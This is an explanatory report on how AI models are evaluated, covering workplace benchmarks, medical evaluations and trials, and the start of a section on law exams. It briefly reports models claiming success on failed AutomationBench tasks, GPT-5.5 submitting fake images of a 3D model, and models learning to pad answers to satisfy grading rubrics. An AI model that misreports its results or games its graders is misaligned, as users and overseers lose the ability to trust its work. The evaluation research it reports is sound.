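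The standard for passing doesn't explain the gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's standard is nominally higher, because the model's work has to match an expert's, while on the Remote Labor Index it only has to be acceptable. But a comparison can also be easier to pass, because a flawed report wins if the expert's is worse, even though a client might reject both.

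The kind of work matters more. GDPval draws on mostly digital occupations, and many of its deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models produce fairly well. The Remote Labor Index has projects involving 72 file types and includes a lot of design and multimedia work, in which the agent has to operate specialized software and judge the result by eye or ear. GDPval also includes images, audio and design files, but its requests give detailed context, and it excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software or communication between people.

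Freelance clients also need the whole job done. If a project has five parts and a model has an independent 50% chance of doing each one acceptably, all five will be acceptable only 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%, of the time. A model can therefore do nearly as well as an expert on single pieces of work and still finish almost no projects.

Length is a less certain explanation. Remote Labor Index projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, about four times as long as a GDPval task, although half of them took 11.5 hours or less. GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but according to 新智元, the Remote Labor Index projects that took people longest were not reliably the hardest for AI.

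By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score to 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's own figure for Fable 5 is 15.8%, which equals 38 of 240 projects, so it probably includes those 22.

Better software around the models accounts for some of this rise. The new harness added a second agent that acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back for changes until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

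### Partial credit, rubric chains and finished workflows

Three other tests show how much a score depends on the scoring rule. APEX, from Mercor, covers four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, corporate lawyer and primary care doctor. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 400 unpublished cases, each with source documents and an expert-written rubric. In one published example, a model must calculate the returns from buying a distributor of heating and cooling supplies. One of the ten criteria accepts a net return between 29.49% and 30.09%.

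An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the average share of criteria met. GPT-5 led with 67.0% in November 2025. A year later, Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 81.1%. This scoring reflects small improvements, but a banker who is given nine correct figures and one wrong one may still make the wrong decision.

JobBench differs from GDPval in both its choice of tasks and its grading. Li and colleagues started with a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over their duties, then built 130 tasks in 35 occupations around the duties workers wanted to hand off. One GDPval task for reporters is to edit a story from a prepared packet of sources. The corresponding JobBench task is to check water-quality data against government guidance over several years, because reporters most wanted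 to delegate fact-checking.

The rubric groups criteria into chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and a chain earns points only if the work meets every criterion in it. The score for a task is

$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r z_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where *w<sub>r</sub>* is the weight of chain *r*, and *z<sub>r</sub>* is 1 if the whole chain passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose one chain has three criteria and a weight of 6, and another has two criteria and a weight of 4. A model that misses a single criterion in the first chain meets four criteria out of five. Simple counting would give it 80%, but JobBench gives it 4/10, or 40%.

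Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in the May 2026 launch paper, scoring 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5.4, which had scored 83.0% on GDPval, scored 38.9%. The harness also affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% with one harness and 30.6% with another.

JobBench limits how difficult its tasks can be. Li and colleagues kept a task only if a set of trial runs together passed more than 90% of its rubric. Across all the tasks they kept, the runs together passed 95.4% of the rubric. This filter helps show that the tasks are fair, but it also removes work that is completely beyond current agents. The remaining tasks are mostly ones that agents can do in pieces but not yet in a single run.

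*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) bases its tasks on workflows from customers of Zapier, a company that connects business software. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary on Slack. The benchmark grades only the final result. A program inspects the simulated apps and gives a point only if every record is right. It also checks for actions the agent should not have taken, such as emailing the whole company in the hope of reaching the right person.

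When the test launched in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 31.4%. The failures at launch were also hard for users to notice, because Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91%.

AutomationBench is deliberately hard, so a low score on it doesn't mean that AI fails at most office automation. The designers started from workflows that had frustrated customers, used AI models to generate the tasks, and then made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant data and misleading records. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even Claude Haiku, a small model, scored 97%.

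Two models with similar overall scores can also solve very different tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. A business choosing between them would need to know which tasks each one could do.

### Which work should a test include?

GDPval covers the digital work on which the economy spends the most. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, disagree with this choice in *GDPx*. They argue that AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few fields where the best models are worth their high price. Many office tasks don't justify paying for a leading model, so they reveal little about progress in the best models. GDPx therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

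GDPx has so far been much harder than GDPval. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November 2026. By November 26, Kan and colleagues reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some failures are refusals, because safety filters stop certain models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended). Kan and colleagues think Gemini 4 Neon leads in biology probably because its rivals refuse more often. A company that needs the work done may not care why a model failed, but a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

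GDPx is more useful for finding out which model is best at difficult, expensive work. A study of how AI might affect employment also needs to include routine work, even when a cheap model can do it, because many people do that work for a living. GDPx also depends on a forecast of where the best models will be worth using, which could be wrong. JobBench's survey offers another basis for choosing tasks, although workers may prefer to keep duties that their employers would be happy to automate.

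GDPval is less closely tied to the economy than its name suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations but then gave each one the same number of tasks, so an occupation that earns ten times as much as another has the same weight in the overall score. The test also covers only 44 of the 831 occupations for which the researchers had wage data, or about 5%. JobBench covers 35 occupations and APEX covers four. All of these tests leave out physical work, so even perfect scores on all of them would give no evidence about most occupations.

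### How quickly work-based tests saturate

| Test | How it grades | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts compare the work with a human expert's | 47.6% (September 2025) | 86.0% (2026, Mercor's leaderboard) |
| Remote Labor Index | People decide whether a client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (2026) |
| APEX | Model judge, share of criteria met | 67.0% (November 2025) | 81.1% (November 2026) |
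| JobBench | Model judge, all-or-nothing chains | 45.9% (May 2026) | – |
| AutomationBench | Program, all-or-nothing tasks | 9.9% (April 2026) | 41.4% (September 2026) |
| GDPx | Pass or fail in law and finance | 12% (early November 2026) | 19.3% (late November 2026) |

Of these tests, GDPval shows the clearest saturation. APEX still separates some of the leading models, but not clearly the top two, which score 81.1% and 80.0% with margins of error of about 2 points each. Mercor's newer APEX-Agents, which tests longer assignments that use several applications, is already close to having the same problem. Its top three scores range from 80.1% to 84.2%, with margins of more than 4 points.

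A benchmark with low initial scores won't necessarily take long to saturate. Scores on AutomationBench rose about 31 points in five months, while scores on APEX rose 14 points in a year from a much higher start. If AutomationBench scores kept rising at that rate, they would pass 90% by the middle of 2027. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen more slowly, perhaps because raising them requires progress in many kinds of software at once.

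GDPval's practical ceiling may also be well below 100%, because graders often disagree about which piece of work is better. Two human experts agreed only 71% of the time. A rough calculation, which ignores ties, shows what this implies. If each grader independently picks the truly better work with probability *q*, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

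This gives *q* ≈ 0.82. A model whose work was slightly better than the expert's on every task would win only about 82% of its comparisons, which is close to where the leading models' scores have clustered. Graders should agree more when one piece of work is much better than the other, so a much better model could still score higher. But a rise from 83% to 86% may be mostly noise.

### Disagreement among experts and errors by model judges

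Some disagreement between graders comes from the work itself, since two good editors may prefer different versions of the same article. But it still makes individual results unreliable. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they thought the model's work was better in about 23% of cases. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't correct for a preference that graders share, such as one for attractive slides over correct ones.

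Model judges are much cheaper than human ones, and some seem nearly as good. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks, because two graders choosing at random between two pieces of work would agree half the time. The automated grader beat that rate by 16 points, and the experts beat it by 21.

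The Remote Labor Index gives a stronger reason for caution about AI judges. It calibrated one on the work of older models and then tried it on newer ones. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it inflated Opus 4.8's rate to about 2.5 times the true figure and GPT-5.5's to nearly 3 times. GPT-5.5's true rate of 6.3% would become almost 19%, higher than the human-graded rate of the much stronger Fable 5. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and the only way to detect this was to open the file and inspect the shape. Judging such work takes the same skills as doing it, much as grading advanced mathematics requires a judge that can do the mathematics.

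Narrow criteria make judging easier. An AI model can check whether a memo gives a return between 29.49% and 30.09% more reliably than it can decide which of two memos is better. On JobBench, two different model judges gave scores within 0.7 points of each other, and the cheaper one cost about $2 per full run, compared with about $40 for the other. The judges agree with each other, but they could be making the same mistakes, which only a comparison with human experts would reveal.

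A judge may also favor work by models like itself, which Patwardhan and colleagues mention as a limitation. APEX used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge in 2025, and the top three models in November 2026 were all from Google. That ranking is weak evidence of bias, because the same judge had earlier ranked GPT-5 first. Using judges from several companies would be a simple way to check for it. AutomationBench avoids the problem by grading with a program, but it can only include work whose outcome a program can verify.

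### Practice on public tasks and rubrics

Work-based tests are as exposed to practice effects as other benchmarks. Mercor's GDPval leaderboard gives an idea of how large these effects might be, because it includes results on both the public tasks and a held-out set that Mercor made.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's held-out tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
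| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The drops could mean that developers trained their models on the public tasks or close imitations of them. Mercor's held-out tasks could also simply be harder. The change in ranking is some evidence that developers trained on the public tasks, because Fable 5 scored lowest on those and highest on the held-out ones. If the held-out tasks were only harder, the ranking should have stayed roughly the same. But with so few models and such close scores, chance could explain part of the change.

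When Bencheck and colleagues published 100 practice cases for APEX, they tested ten models on both these and the 400 hidden cases, before developers had much chance to train on either. Most models scored lower on the public cases, one of them by 11.9 points. Scores on two sets of tasks from the same company can therefore differ by that much without any practice effect. The drops of 23 to 27 points between GDPval's public tasks and Mercor's extension are harder to explain this way, though those sets come from different makers and may differ more.

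Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent a model from learning what graders reward. A model trained on thousands of similar rubrics may learn to mention everything a grader is likely to look for, whether or not it helps the reader. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, which may be why OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. AutomationBench's designers ran training experiments on their own test to find out how a model might cheat, then tightened the scoring. They also released 600 tasks that developers can use for training. Some of the rapid rise in scores on the private tasks may come from practice on these tasks, although a model that has learned to handle messy business records should also be more useful in an office.

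### Small samples, high costs and interested sponsors

Realistic tasks are expensive to create, so most of these tests have few of them. Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 on the first 200 APEX tasks, or more than $2,500 each. Running the tests can also be expensive. With a limit of $150 per project, testing Fable 5 on the full Remote Labor Index could have cost up to $36,000 in computing, excluding reviewers' pay.

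Small samples make the rankings uncertain. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were 2 points apart on the Remote Labor Index, a difference of about five projects that could easily be due to chance. On GDPx, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, roughly as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2. Results for single occupations are even less certain. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, so a win rate of 50% has a standard error of about 22 points. Having several experts grade each attempt makes the score for those five tasks more precise, but five tasks are still a small sample of an accountant's or a nurse's work.

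Another reason for caution is that some of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. OpenAI created GDPval and sells models that compete on it. The launch results did not obviously favor OpenAI, since a model from Anthropic, its main rival, came first. But OpenAI also chooses which tests to mention in its announcements, and it can stop featuring one whenever another makes its models look better. Zapier, which made AutomationBench, sells automation services and benefits when models get better at using business software.

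Mercor's position is the most complicated because it sells training data and practice environments to the developers whose models it ranks. It also connects experts with AI laboratories, and says that the top five use its services. Investors have valued it at $10 billion. A large gap between public and held-out scores gives developers a reason to buy more data, and a customer that trains on Mercor's material may do better on Mercor's tests because both reflect the same ideas of good work. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, but an independent group could check them by having experts with no link to Mercor write new tasks for the same four jobs and seeing whether the models keep their ranking.

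## What do evaluations in medicine show that exams do not?

Exams measure a model's medical knowledge, but not whether patients or doctors can get that knowledge out of it, or whether anyone recovers sooner as a result. Medicine is a good field for finding out, because its researchers are used to testing treatments in randomized trials and have begun to test AI the same way. So far, this knowledge has carried over fairly well to written advice for clinicians but poorly to conversations with the public. In a large trial in Kenya, using AI had no measurable effect on patients' health.

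### Licensing exams

MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, with a pass mark of about 60%. Models first failed such tests, then passed them, and then got nearly perfect scores. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) collected 388 medical benchmarks and ran eight of the most promising on a range of current models. The top three models all scored at least 85% on three tests of medical knowledge, so the paper left those tests out of its ranking.

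A licensing exam is cheap to run because a program can grade thousands of answers without a doctor. It can show that a model recognizes the right answer after someone else has examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and listed the options. But models also score well on exam questions that refer to a medical image without seeing the image, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model can read a scan.

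### How HealthBench grades a conversation

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses 5,000 simulated conversations between a model and a patient or clinician instead of exam questions. AI models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A group of 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries helped build the test and wrote its 48,562 grading criteria.

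Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something a good answer should contain, and negative points penalize something harmful or wrong. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for conversation *i* is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

where *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *z<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts only the positive points.

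Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for asking how long the fever has lasted and 7 for explaining when to seek urgent care, and subtracts 6 for recommending an unsafe dose of medicine. An answer that does all three earns 5 + 7 − 6 = 6 of 12 possible points, or 50%. An answer that only explains when to seek urgent care earns 7 of 12, or 58%. The second answer rightly scores higher, but the scores are close, and someone who sees only the scores can't tell that the first answer was dangerous and the second just incomplete.

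An answer that recommended the unsafe dose and did nothing else would score −50%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure, which keeps negative scores for individual conversations and raises the final average to zero only if it is negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If a model scored −50% on one conversation and 100% on another, its average would be 25% under the official method and 50% under the other.

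### Can doctors agree on a good answer?

When HealthBench came out, its judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is limited reassurance, because much of the physicians' agreement could have arisen by chance. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians, who agreed on whether an answer met a criterion in 77.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met in 77% of judgments, and two doctors marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²).

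Differences in how strictly individual physicians judged explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or was noise. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Test writers could remove some of the disagreement by giving more information, although these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

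*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of how well rubrics detect false statements in medical answers, finds that adding criteria to a rubric helps at first, but that the benefit then levels off.

HealthBench scores rose quickly at first, with OpenAI reporting 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3, a later reasoning model. On a harder subset, GPT-4o scored 0.0%, quite possibly because the scoring rule raised a negative average to zero. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' own written answers by April 2025. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chatbot-style answers to medical questions.

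By late 2026, HealthBench had stopped separating models. InclusionMed ran it on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to much smaller ones, and dropped it because the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points. It did not group HealthBench with the exams with scores above 85%, so scores seem to have stalled before models mastered the test. Disagreement among the doctors who set the standard may be one reason.

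### Questions from working clinicians

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases selected from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. At launch, physicians' written answers scored 43.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% and a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0%, according to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*. In the later InclusionMed tests, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4% in every category of clinical work, so its overall score must also be above 61%.

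Details of the test setup can change these scores by more than the gap between rival products. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question. For example, a clinician might ask what the FODMAP diet is and then ask for a table of permitted foods. The standard harness passed on only the last message, so a model had to make the table without knowing which diet it was for. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the whole conversation, their own system's score rose from 61.0% to 66.0% without any change to the system. Gemini was the judge for both scores. With GPT-5 as the judge, the higher score was 58.5%. The two researchers work for a company that sells medical AI, but their findings make its product's claimed lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians harder to trust.

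The results by type of task are more useful than the average. The ten best models in the InclusionMed ranking had a median score of 69.1% for communicating with patients, 55.5% for clinical decisions and 47.0% for medical calculations. Their scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21.0% to 62.5%. The medians for communication and calculation are less certain than the one for clinical decisions, because the five benchmarks in the ranking together contain only 32 tasks on patient communication and 34 on calculation.

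PhysicianBench tests action as well as advice. It gives an agent 100 cases in a simulated electronic health record, where the agent has to find information, place orders and document what it did. The agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. The table compares the top five models in the InclusionMed ranking on planning and carrying out treatment, which both tests cover.

| Model | HealthBench Professional, treatment tasks | PhysicianBench, treatment tasks |
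|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 44.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8% | 56.5% |

The two OpenAI models score highest on written answers but lowest on carrying out the work. On all 100 PhysicianBench cases, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 62 and GPT-6 Astra passed 46, a gap of a little more than two standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The rankings may differ between the two tests because GPT-5.4, which judges HealthBench Professional, favors answers from related models, or because placing the right order takes different skills from describing it. A hospital choosing a model to work in its records would choose badly if it relied on the written-answer scores in the first column.

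Tests like these cost far more than exams to create but little to run. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $1.68 per task and Fable 5.1 about $4.12, averaged over the five benchmarks, although their overall scores differed by no more than a tenth of a point. These estimates exclude the cost of the judge and some tools.

A high score on HealthBench Professional mostly means the answers match accepted practice. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI research neglects real treatment outcomes, traced about 89% of the test's clinical criteria to published guidelines. Following guidelines is usually good for patients, but the test can't measure whether it was good for a particular patient.

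### Members of the public with a chatbot

By early 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health. They have to decide for themselves what to mention, whereas an exam question already includes the relevant details. HealthBench Professional's rubrics assess eight qualities, and seven of the top ten models were weakest at gathering and clarifying information. A randomized study at the University of Oxford shows how much this can matter.

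In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave fictional medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

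When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

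The transcripts show where the conversations went wrong. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, people often failed to choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

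The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. The models' accuracy on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions was largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Tests with AI models playing the patients didn't predict the failures either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

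The models' exam knowledge carried over to the scenarios when they worked alone, but not to the people using them. Like METR's trial with programmers, this study therefore measured something that testing the model alone could not. Its participants weren't ill, however, so they had less reason to describe symptoms carefully or keep asking questions. Ten scenarios are also a small sample of medicine.

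The researchers paid participants £2.25 each, or only about £2,900 in total, for evidence that exams could not have supplied. The bigger drawback was the delay. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, but the study did not appear in *Nature Medicine* until February 2026, when all three models were well behind the best available. Newer models may ask better questions, but the study didn't test them.

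### Counting harmful advice

NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, counts harmful errors separately instead of including them in an average score. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, drew their cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients. They altered details to protect privacy and kept 100 cases in ten specialties. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, and three physicians rated how much each would help or harm the patient. The list came to 4,249 actions across all cases.

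The benchmark can then distinguish errors of commission, where a model recommends something harmful, from errors of omission, where it leaves out something the patient needs. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

One case concerns a woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with the dose, using extra medication and a slower infusion.

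The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 general and medical models and four specialized clinical tools. The clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering, had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. An earlier study cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) used a different method and found unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, depending on the model.

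The omission figure partly reflects a strict standard. The grader often counted an action as missing when the model had implied but not stated it, and many omissions concerned counseling or follow-up, which a busy doctor might add without prompting. The rates therefore describe what could happen if someone followed the advice to the letter, and they don't predict how many patients would be hurt. Doing nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

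Wu and colleagues also tested 101 doctors on these cases. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, though doctors with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. When doctors used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left out its good suggestions. Plans that combined all of its recommendations with the doctors' own would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or the model's.

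As in the Oxford study, people didn't make full use of the information the model could provide, but here they did benefit from it. This may be because doctors know which facts matter and can judge an answer, but GPT-5.4 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4o. The study tests plans on paper, so it can't show what would happen to patients.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training instead of a full medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the notes as a clinician types them. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one makes the clinician read a warning before continuing.

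*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an early study, covered 39,849 visits, with half of the clinicians using AI Consult. It reported that those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. When GPT-4.1 judged the visits instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%, which is another reason for caution about model judges. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, both of which had an interest in a good result.

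A later randomized trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore couldn't show whether AI Consult prevented treatment failures.

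The tool did improve what clinicians wrote down. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. They also judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases.

In Kenya, the model's medical knowledge did carry over to practice, at least as far as the clinicians' notes. GPT-4o was also tested in the Oxford study, where it did not help members of the public. The conditions in Kenya were much closer to those of an exam, because a trained person had already examined the patient and recorded the findings, and the tool read them without anyone having to ask it a question.

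Better decisions can fail to produce a measurable improvement in patients' health for several reasons. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. With a failure rate of 2% and about 4,700 patients in each group, a difference needs to be roughly 0.6 percentage points to reach statistical significance, so the tool would have had to prevent more than a quarter of all failures. This simple estimate ignores the grouping of patients by clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rarer outcomes, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda also already had unusually good quality controls, which left less for AI to improve.

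Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and, with the tool double-checking her work, sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Otherwise, she says, "that child would have just gone home." Finding the defect could matter greatly to the child without changing the number of treatment failures counted after two weeks.

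Running GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient. People did most of the work in the trial, including screening 17,626 patients, following up those who enrolled and having experts review thousands of records. This work made it possible to test whether patients did better, which none of the cheaper studies could do.

The trial also tested a model, GPT-4o, that was out of date before the results appeared. When enrollment began in April 2025, OpenAI already had o3, which scored nearly twice as high on HealthBench, and by the time the results came out in June 2026, GPT-4o was several generations old. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. A stronger model might write better warnings, but that wouldn't by itself make clinicians follow them. The findings about how clinicians respond may therefore stay relevant longer than the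 findings about GPT-4o.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Some of the strongest evidence that AI can improve medical care comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested software built to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The software can't answer questions or write a treatment plan, so the trial provides little evidence about whether general models such as ChatGPT or Claude can improve care.

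In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this method or screening with AI. Lund University explains that the AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

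The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are defined as cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). This rate is a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds, because a program can find more cancers without missing fewer. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

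That is a 12% reduction, but it was not statistically significant. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse than the usual method by more than a margin set in advance. This matters because the AI method also takes less of radiologists' time.

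Based on the published rates, screening found an estimated 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. There were about 80 extra detections but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to find out whether the method saves lives.

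Even the existing result required up to two years of follow-up after screening, so the software was at least two years old when *The Lancet* published the trial in January 2026. A hospital that buys a newer version has to assume that it works at least as well as the one in the trial. That assumption is safer for software that still does one narrow task than for a general model whose successor may behave differently in every conversation.

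## What do evaluations in law measure?

Most evaluations in law measure how closely a model's answer matches what lawyers wrote in advance. Current models do well on short questions. On longer assignments, they meet most of the criteria but usually omit something required. Evaluations seldom track the outcome of the work, such as a court ruling, so law has little to compare with the patient trials in Kenya and Sweden.

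### The bar exam

Many US states license lawyers with the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. When two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, tested GPT-4, it scored 297. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, that was well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

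A percentile also depends on who else took the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the 90th-percentile figure to February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many February test-takers failed the exam the previous July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that Martínez put the same score at about the 68th percentile, an estimate the original researchers rejected.

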